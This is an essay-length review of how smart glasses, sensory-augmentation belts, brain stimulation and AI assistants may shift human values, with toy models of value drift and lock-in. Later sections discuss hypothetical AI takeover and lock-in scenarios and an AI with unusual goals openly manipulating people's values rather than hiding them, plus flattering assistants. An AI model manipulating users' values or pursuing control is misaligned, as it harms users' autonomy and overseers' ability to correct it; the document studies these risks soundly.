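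Changes that enter laws and concepts take years but are harder to reverse. Much of the world still opposes commercial whaling, long after most people stopped listening to the record, though Japan resumed the practice in 2019. The concept of brain death has lasted more than half a century, though newer techniques have reopened the argument about when death occurs. *The moral life of organs in an age of technological innovation* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a method in which doctors declare a patient dead because the heart has stopped, then restart blood flow to part of the body to keep the organs healthy. If death means circulation has stopped for good, restarting it makes the declaration look doubtful. A country could return to the older definition of death by changing the law, but patients waiting for transplants would then lose organs that doctors now consider permissible to take.

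## Smart glasses, added senses and brain stimulation

In the experiments on faces and tissue samples, the AI appeared on an ordinary screen, and people could look away from it. A device that someone wears or has implanted can affect what she perceives all day. Smart glasses label, change or hide parts of what she sees. Compass belts supply information that people cannot normally sense. Electrodes act directly on the brain, and doctors have seen them alter patients' tastes, moods and ambitions. The evidence that a device can change what someone wants is strongest for brain stimulation, but much of it comes from single patients and usually did not involve AI.

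### Glasses that label a scene and glasses that alter it

AI glasses contain cameras and microphones. A language model that can also process images and sound identifies what is in front of the wearer, who hears a description through small speakers or reads it in a lens. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, linked a pair of Meta's camera glasses to a face-search website and a language model. Strangers' names, and sometimes their home addresses, then appeared on the students' phones.

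*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) calls such labels annotations, because the wearer can tell them apart from the street behind them. Glasses alter her reality when she mistakes something virtual for part of the street. Rosenberg explains this with distal attribution, the brain's habit of treating a sensation as coming from something outside the body. When a hiker's stick sinks into mud, she feels the change only in her hand but perceives soft ground at the other end of the stick.

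To seem real, a virtual object must stay in place as the wearer moves and respond sensibly to her and to real objects. Sight, sound and touch must also be synchronized. In research at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s, a mismatch of 70 milliseconds could spoil the effect. People don't accept a table that their leg passes through, but they do accept one they can barely see in a dark room, so the picture doesn't have to be sharp.

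Software can also hide things. In 2025 the Belgian engineer Stijn Spanhove built an app for Snap's glasses that used Google's Gemini model to find advertisements in the street and cover them with red rectangles. The wearer could tell from the rectangles that something was hidden, but she might not have noticed if the software had covered the advertisements with an image of the surrounding wall.

Suppose Marta's glasses hid everyone sleeping outdoors. Her attention to people in need would fall to 0 while her attention to danger stayed at 1, so her support for the shelter would be (3 × 0) − (2 × 1) = −2. She would sign the petition even though her values hadn't changed. A label reading "unknown man, two burglaries nearby" might also turn her against the shelter, but she could still look at the man and judge for herself, which she couldn't do if the glasses hid him.

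We don't know whether such glasses would eventually change her values. After years of not seeing homeless people, she might care less about them, or she might care as much as ever whenever she read about them.

### Forecasts about altered streets, and one experiment

Rosenberg expects companies to sell "virtual product placements" tailored to each wearer. A sports fan might see a passer-by wearing his team's jersey with an advert for a bar a few blocks ahead, while the people around him see something else. Rosenberg suggests regulators require such placements to glow or shimmer.

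McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need Responsible XR?*, also worry that people would lose a shared reality. Two neighbours arguing about the shelter could walk down the same street and see different things. The paper raises the possibility of "perceptual rights", which would limit how others may alter what a person perceives. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, proposes that users should always be able to contest and override what an AI does in such systems, and that the AI should make its intentions visible. Users need both, because they can't override a change they haven't noticed.

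All three papers offer arguments or designs, and none tests whether altered scenes change people's attitudes or values. A 2019 experiment did find a smaller effect. Mark Roman Miller, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues at Stanford University used a headset to show people a virtual person sitting on one of two real chairs, then asked them to take a seat. Everyone who kept the headset on chose the other chair. So did 72 percent of those who had taken it off, although they could see that both chairs were empty. The experiment measured only a single act a few moments later, but it shows that what people see through a headset can still influence them just after they take it off.

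### What people were wearing by 2026

EssilorLuxottica, which makes camera glasses with Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most have no display, so they can describe a scene only aloud. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, released in September 2025, adds a small screen in one lens for messages, captions and directions.

Convincingly altering what a person sees requires a headset. Rosenberg considers the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 the first consumer devices to do it, but both are too bulky for most people to wear in the street. Meta has also shown a prototype of lighter glasses, Orion, and McGill and colleagues cite a projected cost of $10,000 for them. Millions of people wear glasses that can annotate the world, but glasses that alter it all day are still only a forecast.

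### How people rethought privacy when they met Google Glass

The most relevant study of smart glasses and human values, Kudina and Verbeek's *Ethics from Within* (2019), examined online discussions about an earlier product, Google Glass, to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. Kudina and Verbeek were responding to the problem, described by the British scholar David Collingridge in 1980, that a new technology is easy to change before people know its effects but hard to change by the time they do. They add that the technology may by then have changed the values people use to judge it. They therefore studied early reactions, hoping to anticipate such changes from evidence.

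The discussions can't show how many people adopted the new meanings, such as the courtesy of leaving strangers alone, or how long they kept them. People who write about a gadget online are not typical of the public, and few of them could have worn Glass, because Google at first sold it only to selected testers for 1,500 dollars.

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, but people still worried about secret filming. Meta's glasses have a light that comes on during recording, although the news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it for about 60 dollars. The newer glasses also look like ordinary sunglasses, which may matter more than the light. If Dewey was right that people rethink their values when a situation feels wrong, a camera that nobody notices won't lead them to rethink anything.

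### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt, from the University of Osnabrück in Germany, gives people a sense of direction that humans otherwise lack. It contains a compass and a ring of vibrating elements. The one nearest north vibrates, so the vibration moves around the waist as the wearer turns. The belt uses no AI, but it shows how people adapt to a new kind of signal.

*Beyond sensory substitution* (Nagel, Carl and colleagues, 2005) reported that six weeks with the belt changed how half of the wearers experienced space. In a longer and more thorough study, *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine young adults wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent at least an hour and a half a day moving about outdoors. Five others did the same outdoor training without a belt.

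*The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, König and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new perception of space, while no one in the comparison group did. One wearer wrote in the sixth week that "space is getting wider and deeper", because places out of sight now seemed present. Wearers' ratings of how well they grasped the layout of their surroundings rose by about 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, compared with 0.007 for the comparison group. The ratings were still rising at the end, so a half-time can't be calculated.

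On the first night after training began, wearers spent more time in the stage of sleep associated with dreaming, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were learning a skill. But they did not become significantly better at finding their way back to the start of a short, winding walk. Expectation may also explain some of what the wearers reported, because they knew they were testing a new sense and the comparison group had no belt. Giving that group belts that vibrated in random directions would have made a better comparison.

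In a larger study, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023), 27 people trained with the belt for six weeks. They and 26 people without a belt then explored a virtual town. The wearers later pointed to buildings about 10 degrees more accurately and reached them about 44 seconds faster. With the belt switched off, they also pointed much closer to north, which shows that they remembered the direction without the vibration. The difference between the groups on this task means little, because nobody had told the other group where north was.

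### What stayed after the signal stopped

Neither study tested people after they had given up the belt for good. The science magazine Nautilus describes one man who did give it up, Udo Wächter. He wore an early version for six weeks in a pilot study and learned to point towards his home from a town 100 miles away. After he stopped wearing it, he felt lost, and he occasionally felt vibrations that were not there.

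A related experiment measured persistence directly. Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, gave people headphones that made the sound of a waterfall seem to come from the north. While the participants sat blindfolded on a rotating chair, the researchers secretly made the sound move half as far as it should have in one condition and twice as far in another.

After 25 minutes of this training, people misjudged how far the chair had turned them, even with the waterfall switched off. In a second test, typically five days later, about four fifths of the change remained. An extra 90 degrees of turning had felt like about 91 degrees before the halved training, and days afterward it felt like about 60. If the effect faded steadily, half of it would be gone in two to three weeks, but one later test isn't enough to tell whether it was still fading.

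These experiments measured experience, navigation and the sense of turning. They did not measure values, though the belt does seem to affect related feelings. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* notes that sighted wearers had reported a strong feeling that they would never get lost again. It also reports emotional effects among eleven blind people who wore the belt for seven weeks, including changes in how safe they felt. Someone who feels safer might explore more and come to value novelty, or might come to dread being without the belt.

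AI could supply much richer signals than a compass. The American company Neosensory sells a wristband that uses machine learning to pick out speech sounds that people with hearing loss often miss, and turns them into vibrations. A belt could also convey software's judgement about where is dangerous. No one has tested a belt that vibrates on the side facing places where software predicts crime, but if Marta wore one, she might begin to feel danger in certain streets, much as König's wearers felt north.

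### The patient who came to love Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device under the skin sends electrical pulses through electrodes that surgeons have placed in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. His deep brain stimulation targeted the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Music had never mattered much to him, though he liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. About six months after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened only to Johnny Cash and bought all the recordings he could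 find. Whenever the batteries ran down or the device accidentally switched off, he lost interest in Cash and went back to his old favourites.

The preference came and went with the current, so it was probably not a coincidence. But this is one man, who knew about his treatment, and liking a singer is an attitude rather than a value. The pulses carried no information about Johnny Cash. They seem to have made the patient ready to love something, and he then heard Cash's song on the radio. Someone who controlled both a patient's stimulator and his playlist might be able to choose what he came to love, though this is speculation.

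### Changes in perception, motivation and personality

People's past experience may also affect what they perceive under stimulation. *Musical Hallucinations in Chronic Pain* reports that two of four patients heard music that wasn't there after doctors stimulated the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Both had long experience as musicians, while the other two patients had no musical training.

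Brain stimulation can change motivation within seconds. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a nearby region in two people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in place to locate the source of their seizures. Both felt that a challenge was coming and were determined to overcome it. One compared it to driving towards a storm that he had to get through. Neither felt this when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current.

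Longer treatment can have more serious effects. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation and ran up large debts. When the device was turned off, his mania stopped and he was rational again, but he still had the debts and was too disabled to leave his bed. In that state, he decided to have the device switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

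The closest evidence on broader priorities comes from Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, who followed 29 Parkinson's patients for 18 to 24 months after surgery. The patients could move much better, yet 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation returned to their jobs. Some may have begun to want different things. The study can't show that the stimulation caused this, because recovering from a long illness could lead anyone to reconsider a job or a marriage.

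Changes in medication make the cause harder to identify. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues (2010) studied 63 Parkinson's patients whose doctors sharply reduced their dopamine drugs after surgery. Thirty-four became apathetic, after about five months on average. Half of those had recovered within a year of the operation. The researchers attributed the apathy mainly to the drug reduction.

### What AI-guided stimulation could do by 2026

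Older brain stimulators send the same pulses all day, while adaptive ones record brain activity and adjust the current in response. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease. It changes the current as certain rhythms in the patient's brain grow stronger or weaker, within limits that a doctor sets. The system is much simpler than a language model.

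Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity that accompanied one woman's severe depression. Her implant delivered a few seconds of stimulation each time it detected the pattern, and her depression improved quickly. The makers of such a system choose its target, which can be too simple. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asked his doctors for a higher voltage because it made him happier. They refused, but a program designed only to maximise reported happiness would have raised it.

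Machine learning has also changed what healthy people see, without surgery. In 2016 Kaoru Amano and colleagues had volunteers look at black-and-white stripes in a brain scanner. A program measured how closely their brain activity resembled the pattern produced by seeing red, and the volunteers earned more money when the match was closer. They did not know what they were being paid for. After three days of training they were more likely to see vertical stripes as reddish, and the effect was still present three to five months later. Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues used a similar method to make people like particular faces more or less. McGill and colleagues discuss a proposal to link a scanner to an AI image generator, which would keep adjusting its pictures to steer a person's mental state. At present these methods require a very expensive scanner and a person lying still inside it.

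Most well-publicised brain implants record brain activity but do not stimulate the brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its software translates paralysed people's brain signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An implant that lets a general-purpose AI system both read and stimulate the brain is still hypothetical. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model in place of a brain and had another program alter its internal activity. Harmful changes reduced the model's performance by more than helpful changes improved it. The simulation involved no human subjects, so it is weak evidence about brains.

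### Whether any trial has measured values

No published trial of smart glasses, compass belts or brain stimulation appears to have measured people's values before and after with a questionnaire such as Schwartz's. Researchers have come closer by studying moral judgements. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region above and behind the right ear, and people were then less harsh in judging failed attempts to harm someone. The disruption was brief, and people judged only individual cases.

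Trials of deep brain stimulation would be well suited to measuring values, since some already compare periods with the current on and off without telling patients which is which. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire would add about six minutes to each period. If patients ranked achievement higher only while the current was on, stimulation would be the likely cause. If their ranking stayed the same while their energy and spending changed, the current would probably have altered how they acted on their values.

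### Removing a device, retraining a brain, inheriting a change

A person can take off a pair of glasses in a second, but what she has learned or done may remain.

| Change | What stops when the device is off | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | Labels and virtual objects | Expectations, such as avoiding a chair where a virtual person sat |
| Compass signal | The vibration or sound | An altered sense of turning, for days at least |
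| Deep brain stimulation | The current, and in one patient the love of Johnny Cash | Debts, broken relationships and any lasting adaptation of the brain |
| Brain training in a scanner | The feedback | Altered colour perception, for three to five months at least |
| Inherited sense | Nothing, because there is no device | The sense itself, in that generation and perhaps its descendants |

So far, only animals have inherited an engineered sense. König and colleagues mention mice that scientists genetically modified to have richer colour vision. These mice have no earlier way of seeing to return to, and they can pass the change to their young. Forecasts of an engineered human nature remain speculative.

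People may also not want to give up a device that can be switched off. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. It made her confident enough to live more freely. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the implant removed, although she had offered to buy it. She told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that it had become part of her. She grieved for it and was not content with the life she had led before she had it.

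The law does little about either problem, because most rules on neurotechnology protect recordings of brain activity. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Deleting recordings can stop a company from using them to steer someone later, but it can't restore the person's earlier tastes or way of seeing.

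The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the change itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain interfaces and virtual reality as possible means. A slow shift in someone's priorities might not count as significant harm. The ban also doesn't help someone like Leggett, who wanted to keep the device that had changed her.

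## AI that follows values it has helped to change

Suppose Marta's AI assistant tries to serve her values, which it learns from her questions and her reactions to its answers. But its answers also influence her. If a year of its summaries leads her to care more about safety, the assistant will learn this and give safety more weight in its next summaries. It will then be serving her values accurately, including the part it helped to create.

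Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most work on alignment treats those wants as fixed. They describe preferences as ranging from passing wants, through practical goals and a person's sense of identity, to values, all of which change as people interact with technology. If an assistant mistakes a person's passing want for a value and keeps acting on that mistake, the want might eventually become a value.

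The same problem affects attempts to measure values with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both reflecting culture and driving it. The paper argues that as AI models describe a culture more precisely, the models become worse at predicting where it will go, because companies use the same technology to build chatbots that change it.

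### A model in which misalignment disappears

An invented example with two numbers shows how good alignment can hide a change in values. Let *v* be the importance people give to safety, measured from where they started, and let *a* be the importance the AI gives it when acting for them. People start at 0, while the AI starts at 1 because of some slant in its training. In each round, people move a share *k* of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves a share *m* of the way towards people:

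*v*(*t* + 1) = *v*(*t*) + *k* × [*a*(*t*) − *v*(*t*)]

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + *m* × [*v*(*t*) − *a*(*t*)]

The distance between them shrinks by a share *k* + *m* every round. People cover *k*/(*k* + *m*) of the original distance, so both settle at *k*/(*k* + *m*). The table shows the results for *m* = 0.1 when the AI's influence is weak (*k* = 0.01) and when it is strong (*k* = 0.1).

| Round | People, weak influence | AI, weak influence | People, strong influence | AI, strong influence |
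|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Eventually | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the company measures misalignment as the distance between people's values and the AI's, that distance ends at zero in both cases, although people's values move much further when the AI's influence is strong. The distance also halves in about three rounds when the influence is strong and about six when it is weak. A company that tracked only this distance would conclude that the AI that changed people more was better.

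Nobody has measured *k* or *m* for a real system, and values are not a single number. But the example shows that a company would need to know what people's values were at the start, or how the values of similar people without the AI have changed.

### What could pull values back

Now suppose something else pulls people back towards 0, reducing their distance from it by 5 percent each round. People and the AI can no longer settle at 0.5, because the pull keeps moving people and the AI follows them. Both eventually return to 0.

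The return is slow, however. With strong influence, people reach about 0.35 after ten rounds and are still at 0.16 after fifty. Once the return is under way, the shift takes about 31 rounds to halve. The pull would halve any shift in 13 or 14 rounds without the AI, but the AI keeps drawing people towards the values they held a little earlier.

Most American adults seem to return to a settled baseline, which could supply such a pull. But children who grow up when everyone around them is at 0.35 may take 0.35 as their baseline.

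Other people could also draw Marta back toward her earlier views, as long as they don't all use the same assistant. If she and her assistant both come to believe that the shelter's residents are dangerous, several years without an incident may also change her mind. But experience corrects factual beliefs more easily than values, because no event in the street can prove that she gives safety too much weight.

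*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) analyses a fuller model of the same kind. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns from that person's past values, while the social environment pulls people towards some values by rewarding them more than others. The environment keeps changing, so people must keep adapting. Here the assistant hinders this adaptation by drawing people towards their own past values.

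If *r* is the strength of the environment's pull, people in the simplest version of this model end up (*k* + *m*)/(*m* × *r*) rounds behind their environment. With the researchers' usual settings (*k* and *m* of 0.1 and *r* of 0.05), the lag is 40 rounds, compared with 20 for someone the assistant does not influence. The assistant is another 10 rounds behind its user. This gap depends only on how fast the assistant learns, so it again does not indicate how strongly the assistant influences the user.

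Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people rely more on an assistant that shares their values, even if both are poorly adapted to the world. After a sudden change in the environment, simulated people whose assistant influenced them strongly stayed poorly adapted and kept using it heavily, while those whose assistant had less influence soon recovered. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape, because users would not notice that the assistant's picture of them was out of date.

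These results follow from assumptions, not from observations of people. The most important assumption is that the environment always changes in a direction worth following. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society began to abandon human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

Developers could also hold the AI itself to a fixed text, such as a list of rights. In the two-number example, pulling *a* back to 0 has the same final result as pulling *v* back, because the other number follows in either case. Whoever wrote the text would then have a lasting influence on everyone who used the AI. When Tomašev and colleagues added values chosen by developers to their model, different groups became more alike even without influencing one another.

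### Drift without limit, one approved step at a time

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, worries that what keeps human values stable will weaken just as AI's influence grows. Human values today have a cultural part, which varies, and a genetic part, which is much the same in nearly everyone and limits how much the cultural part can vary. Dearnaley expects superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people, to make both parts easy to alter through tailored persuasion, drugs, brain implants and genetic engineering. People already take Ozempic to reduce their hunger. Genetic changes would be more lasting, because children would inherit them and nothing would tend to reverse them.

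Dearnaley's argument assumes that alignment succeeds and the AI pursues whatever people want. He compares the result to a self-driving car that steers in whatever direction the weathervane on its front points. The car's movement helps to turn the vane, so following it may not take the passengers anywhere they wanted to go.

Most people might approve each change in values after careful thought. Suppose every generation would accept a shift of 5 points on some scale of values but would be horrified by a shift of 50. Values could still shift by 50 points over ten generations without anyone making a change they objected to. Dearnaley fears that people could end up with values that hardly overlap with ours and that we would reject even if we fully understood them. His personal guess is that the chance of this is roughly 50 percent.

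Values can drift far even if the steps do not all go in the same direction. If values move one unit up or down at random each round, their typical distance from the start is 10 units after 100 rounds and 100 units after 10,000. If a pull back toward the start also removed 5 percent of the distance each round, the typical distance would never exceed about 3 units. How far values drift therefore depends largely on whether any such pull survives.

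Some critics reply that an aligned superintelligence would foresee this. It would know that people are often unsure what they want, so it would not simply obey each generation's latest wishes. One critic adds that even a cautious AI could do better than allow endless drift. It could cure many diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off.

But an AI that foresees the outcome still needs a way to decide whose opinion of it should count. Dearnaley answers that an AI aligned with the people alive at the time would have no reason to prefer their great-grandparents' views, and that giving the first generation a veto would be a form of lock-in. The critics' reply works if the AI has some standard besides current wishes, such as what people would approve if they could see where all the steps led. The AI's makers would have to choose that standard before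 the drift began.

One critic proposes locking in only what people want for its own sake. What they want as a means to something else could still change as they learn. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can separate the two neatly. Thirst feels like an end in itself, although it evolved as a means of survival. Many religious people also want to change their own ends, because they hope to become better believers.

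Another critic doubts that values would keep changing. The critic argues that people change their values when they notice inconsistencies or drawbacks in them, as when strict religious parents realise that their children's schooling will limit the children's careers. Once people had dealt with such problems, their values would stabilise. Dearnaley disagrees, pointing to fashions, which come and go without good reason and could be made permanent by gene editing. Historical evidence can't resolve this disagreement, because no earlier technology could alter the genetic part of human values as directly as gene editing could.

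### When people and AI repeat each other's beliefs

Values could also stop changing too soon. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that people and language models may reinforce each other's beliefs until everyone shares a confident opinion that new evidence can hardly change. They explore the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

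In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new but imprecise measurement and tells an AI their current estimate. The AI combines these estimates and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. Marta would make the same mistake if she told her assistant that the neighbourhood was dangerous, heard the same thing back a week later, and took it as confirmation.

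Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If *n* people use the AI, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by *n* × λ₁ × λ₂ each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back. If this product is below 1, the old evidence loses weight with each pass and everyone approaches the right answer. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new measurements arrive, and the group never reaches the right answer. With 100 people, the product is exactly 1 when both weights are 0.1, so raising either weight is enough to keep the group from the right answer.

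Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so this low threshold may be less alarming than it seems for an AI with a billion users. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. It concerns a question with a right answer, whereas on a question of values, people may have no measurements to correct them. The same loop might then entrench whatever most of them thought at the start.

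In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each of 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had no information except their opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can work in ordinary language, but language models may give in to an authority more readily than people do.

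The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 exchanges between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

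The results were mixed. Over the year, these concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an older one. This fits the hypothesis, because newer versions had learned from more recent human writing. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall after new versions arrived, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

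A narrower range of topics is also weak evidence of narrower values. People may have found that a new version was good at certain tasks and used it mostly for those. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be just as religious as before. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

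### How values could be fixed for millions of years

A population whose opinions have converged can still change its mind later. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine what could prevent that. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that it would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. They mostly argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

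Past regimes lost control of their values for reasons that AGI could remove. Leaders died and their successors had other ideas, whereas software doesn't age. Soldiers and officials refused to obey, but AI systems could do their jobs. Foreign powers invaded, which could not happen under a world government. New technologies favoured new values, but a sufficiently dominant institution could control technological development. Ageing may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer.

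An institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. Writing does this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. An AI system trained to understand the founders' values could answer such questions, and computers can copy it almost perfectly. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point in the data, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 3 in a million. Using more copies lowers that chance further, and storing them on different continents keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

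Next, the institution would have to keep its AI systems loyal as they learned about the world. For an important decision, it could start up fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different way, and follow the majority. Newly reset systems could supervise older ones. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

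Finally, the institution would need enough power to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. With far more AI systems than people, it could watch everyone. They consider loyalty the least certain part of the argument, because it requires solving the alignment problem, which no one has done yet.

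Lock-in could happen without a tyrant or a single decision. If AI greatly sped up wars and changes of government, leaders might strengthen their institutions just to survive the next few decades, and later generations could easily extend these arrangements. Countries might also create a permanent body for a good purpose, such as banning weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be desirable, for example to protect basic rights or to stop anyone from locking in something worse.

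### Spreading values without taking over

The researcher Katja Grace points out that an AI with unusual values could promote them without seizing power. People's tastes and customs have always been changeable, and an AI could influence them openly. Her deliberately silly example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design an appealing flag with that pattern, invent a slang word for it, or mention it approvingly in conversations with millions of people.

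Grace thinks an AI with unusual goals would often be making a mistake if it hid them until it could take control, which is what many discussions of AI risk assume it would do. The AI may value a small share of influence over the future as much as an equally small chance of controlling all of it, and the influence is much easier to get. AIs could therefore start trying to change human values long before any of them was capable of a takeover, though these attempts would be easier to see than a secret plan.

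In the two-number example, such an AI could succeed just by never moving towards people (*m* = 0). People would eventually move all the way to 1, however weak its influence. With *k* at 0.001, half of the change would take about 700 rounds. A pull back to 0 would keep people from reaching 1. With *k* at 0.01 and a pull of 5 percent per round, they would stop at about 0.17.

Grace is unsure how bad this would be. People would lose little by living with more red stripes, and they might enjoy whatever the AI made to promote them. The harm depends on how demanding the AI's values are. An AI that wanted people to spend all their time drawing stripes would leave them no time for anything else.

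### When the levels reinforce or check one another

Suppose Marta loses her bookkeeping job to software and has no secure income. This material change makes safety matter more to her, so she reads more about burglaries. At the interface level, her feed and her assistant adapt to what she reads and show her more about crime. She buys the doorbell camera, and at the perceptual level, its alerts lead her to see strangers as threats. She signs the petition against the shelter, and so do enough of her neighbours that the council cancels it. More people then sleep outdoors on her street, the camera sends more alerts, and the loop starts again.

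If she has a secure income, the same job loss could have the opposite effect. She might spend her free days helping homeless people, get to know many of them, and recognise them when they appear on the camera. Her assistant would learn to tell her about housing rather than break-ins. Her experience at the material level would then limit the influence of the other two levels.

Suppose a change of size 1 at one level returns from the other levels as a further change of *g*, which returns as *g*², and so on. For *g* between −1 and 1, the total change is 1/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original change. If the other levels counteract the change and *g* is −0.5, two thirds of it remains. If *g* is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. No study has measured *g*, and most experiments cover one level at a time, so they could miss both amplification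 and counteraction.

Feedback between levels can also slow change. In an extension of Tomašev and colleagues' model, institutions follow people's values, people adapt to institutions, and AI assistants hold people to their past values. They call the result "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to institutions, society changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. Adding assistants with the usual settings reduces the speed from half to a third. This slowdown differs from the risk that people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their labour, because it can occur even while institutions remain fully responsive.

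### Drifting too far or stopping too soon

Guarding against one of these dangers can make the other worse. An AI that follows people closely won't hold them to outdated values, but it also won't resist if their values drift. An AI with a fixed standard resists drift but preserves the standard's mistakes. For example, an AI that had locked in American opinions in 1972 would have kept giving weight to support for laws against interracial marriage. An AI that instead held to the Supreme Court's 1967 ruling striking down such laws would have protected couples from public opinion.

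Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant, which would reduce its influence and update its picture of the user more quickly when the user fell behind a changing world. In their simulations, this method greatly speeds up recovery from sudden changes. It doesn't help with drift, because the method requires knowing which changes in the world people ought to follow. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should give some weight to their past and future values as well as their present ones. An assistant that learns only from a person's history gives no weight to that person's future values.

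Finnveden and colleagues suggest a different compromise, an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would leave room to correct mistakes. But if AI influences how people vote and what they conclude when they reflect, values could still drift through the approved processes. The compromise works only if people form their opinions somewhat independently of the AI.

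A society whose values are drifting can in principle turn back, though the people who would have wanted to may no longer exist, whereas a locked-in society can't turn back even if everyone regrets the result. Drift can also end in lock-in, because the society may at some point adopt values that lead it to prevent further change. The values that became permanent would be whichever ones people happened to hold at the time. If the chance of this kind of lock-in were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within 700 years would be about 50 percent.

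## Telling acceptable value change from the objectionable kind, and limiting the latter

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert. The friend who took him loves jazz, and he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. It is hard work at first, but he comes to love the music. Elsa doesn't care for jazz until she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

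Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, uses these two cases to argue that a change in values can be objectionable because of how it happened. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste can't explain why her case seems worse. Ammann starts from the claim that human values are malleable (2023, *1. Premise one*). If they were fixed, nobody would need to ask which changes are acceptable.

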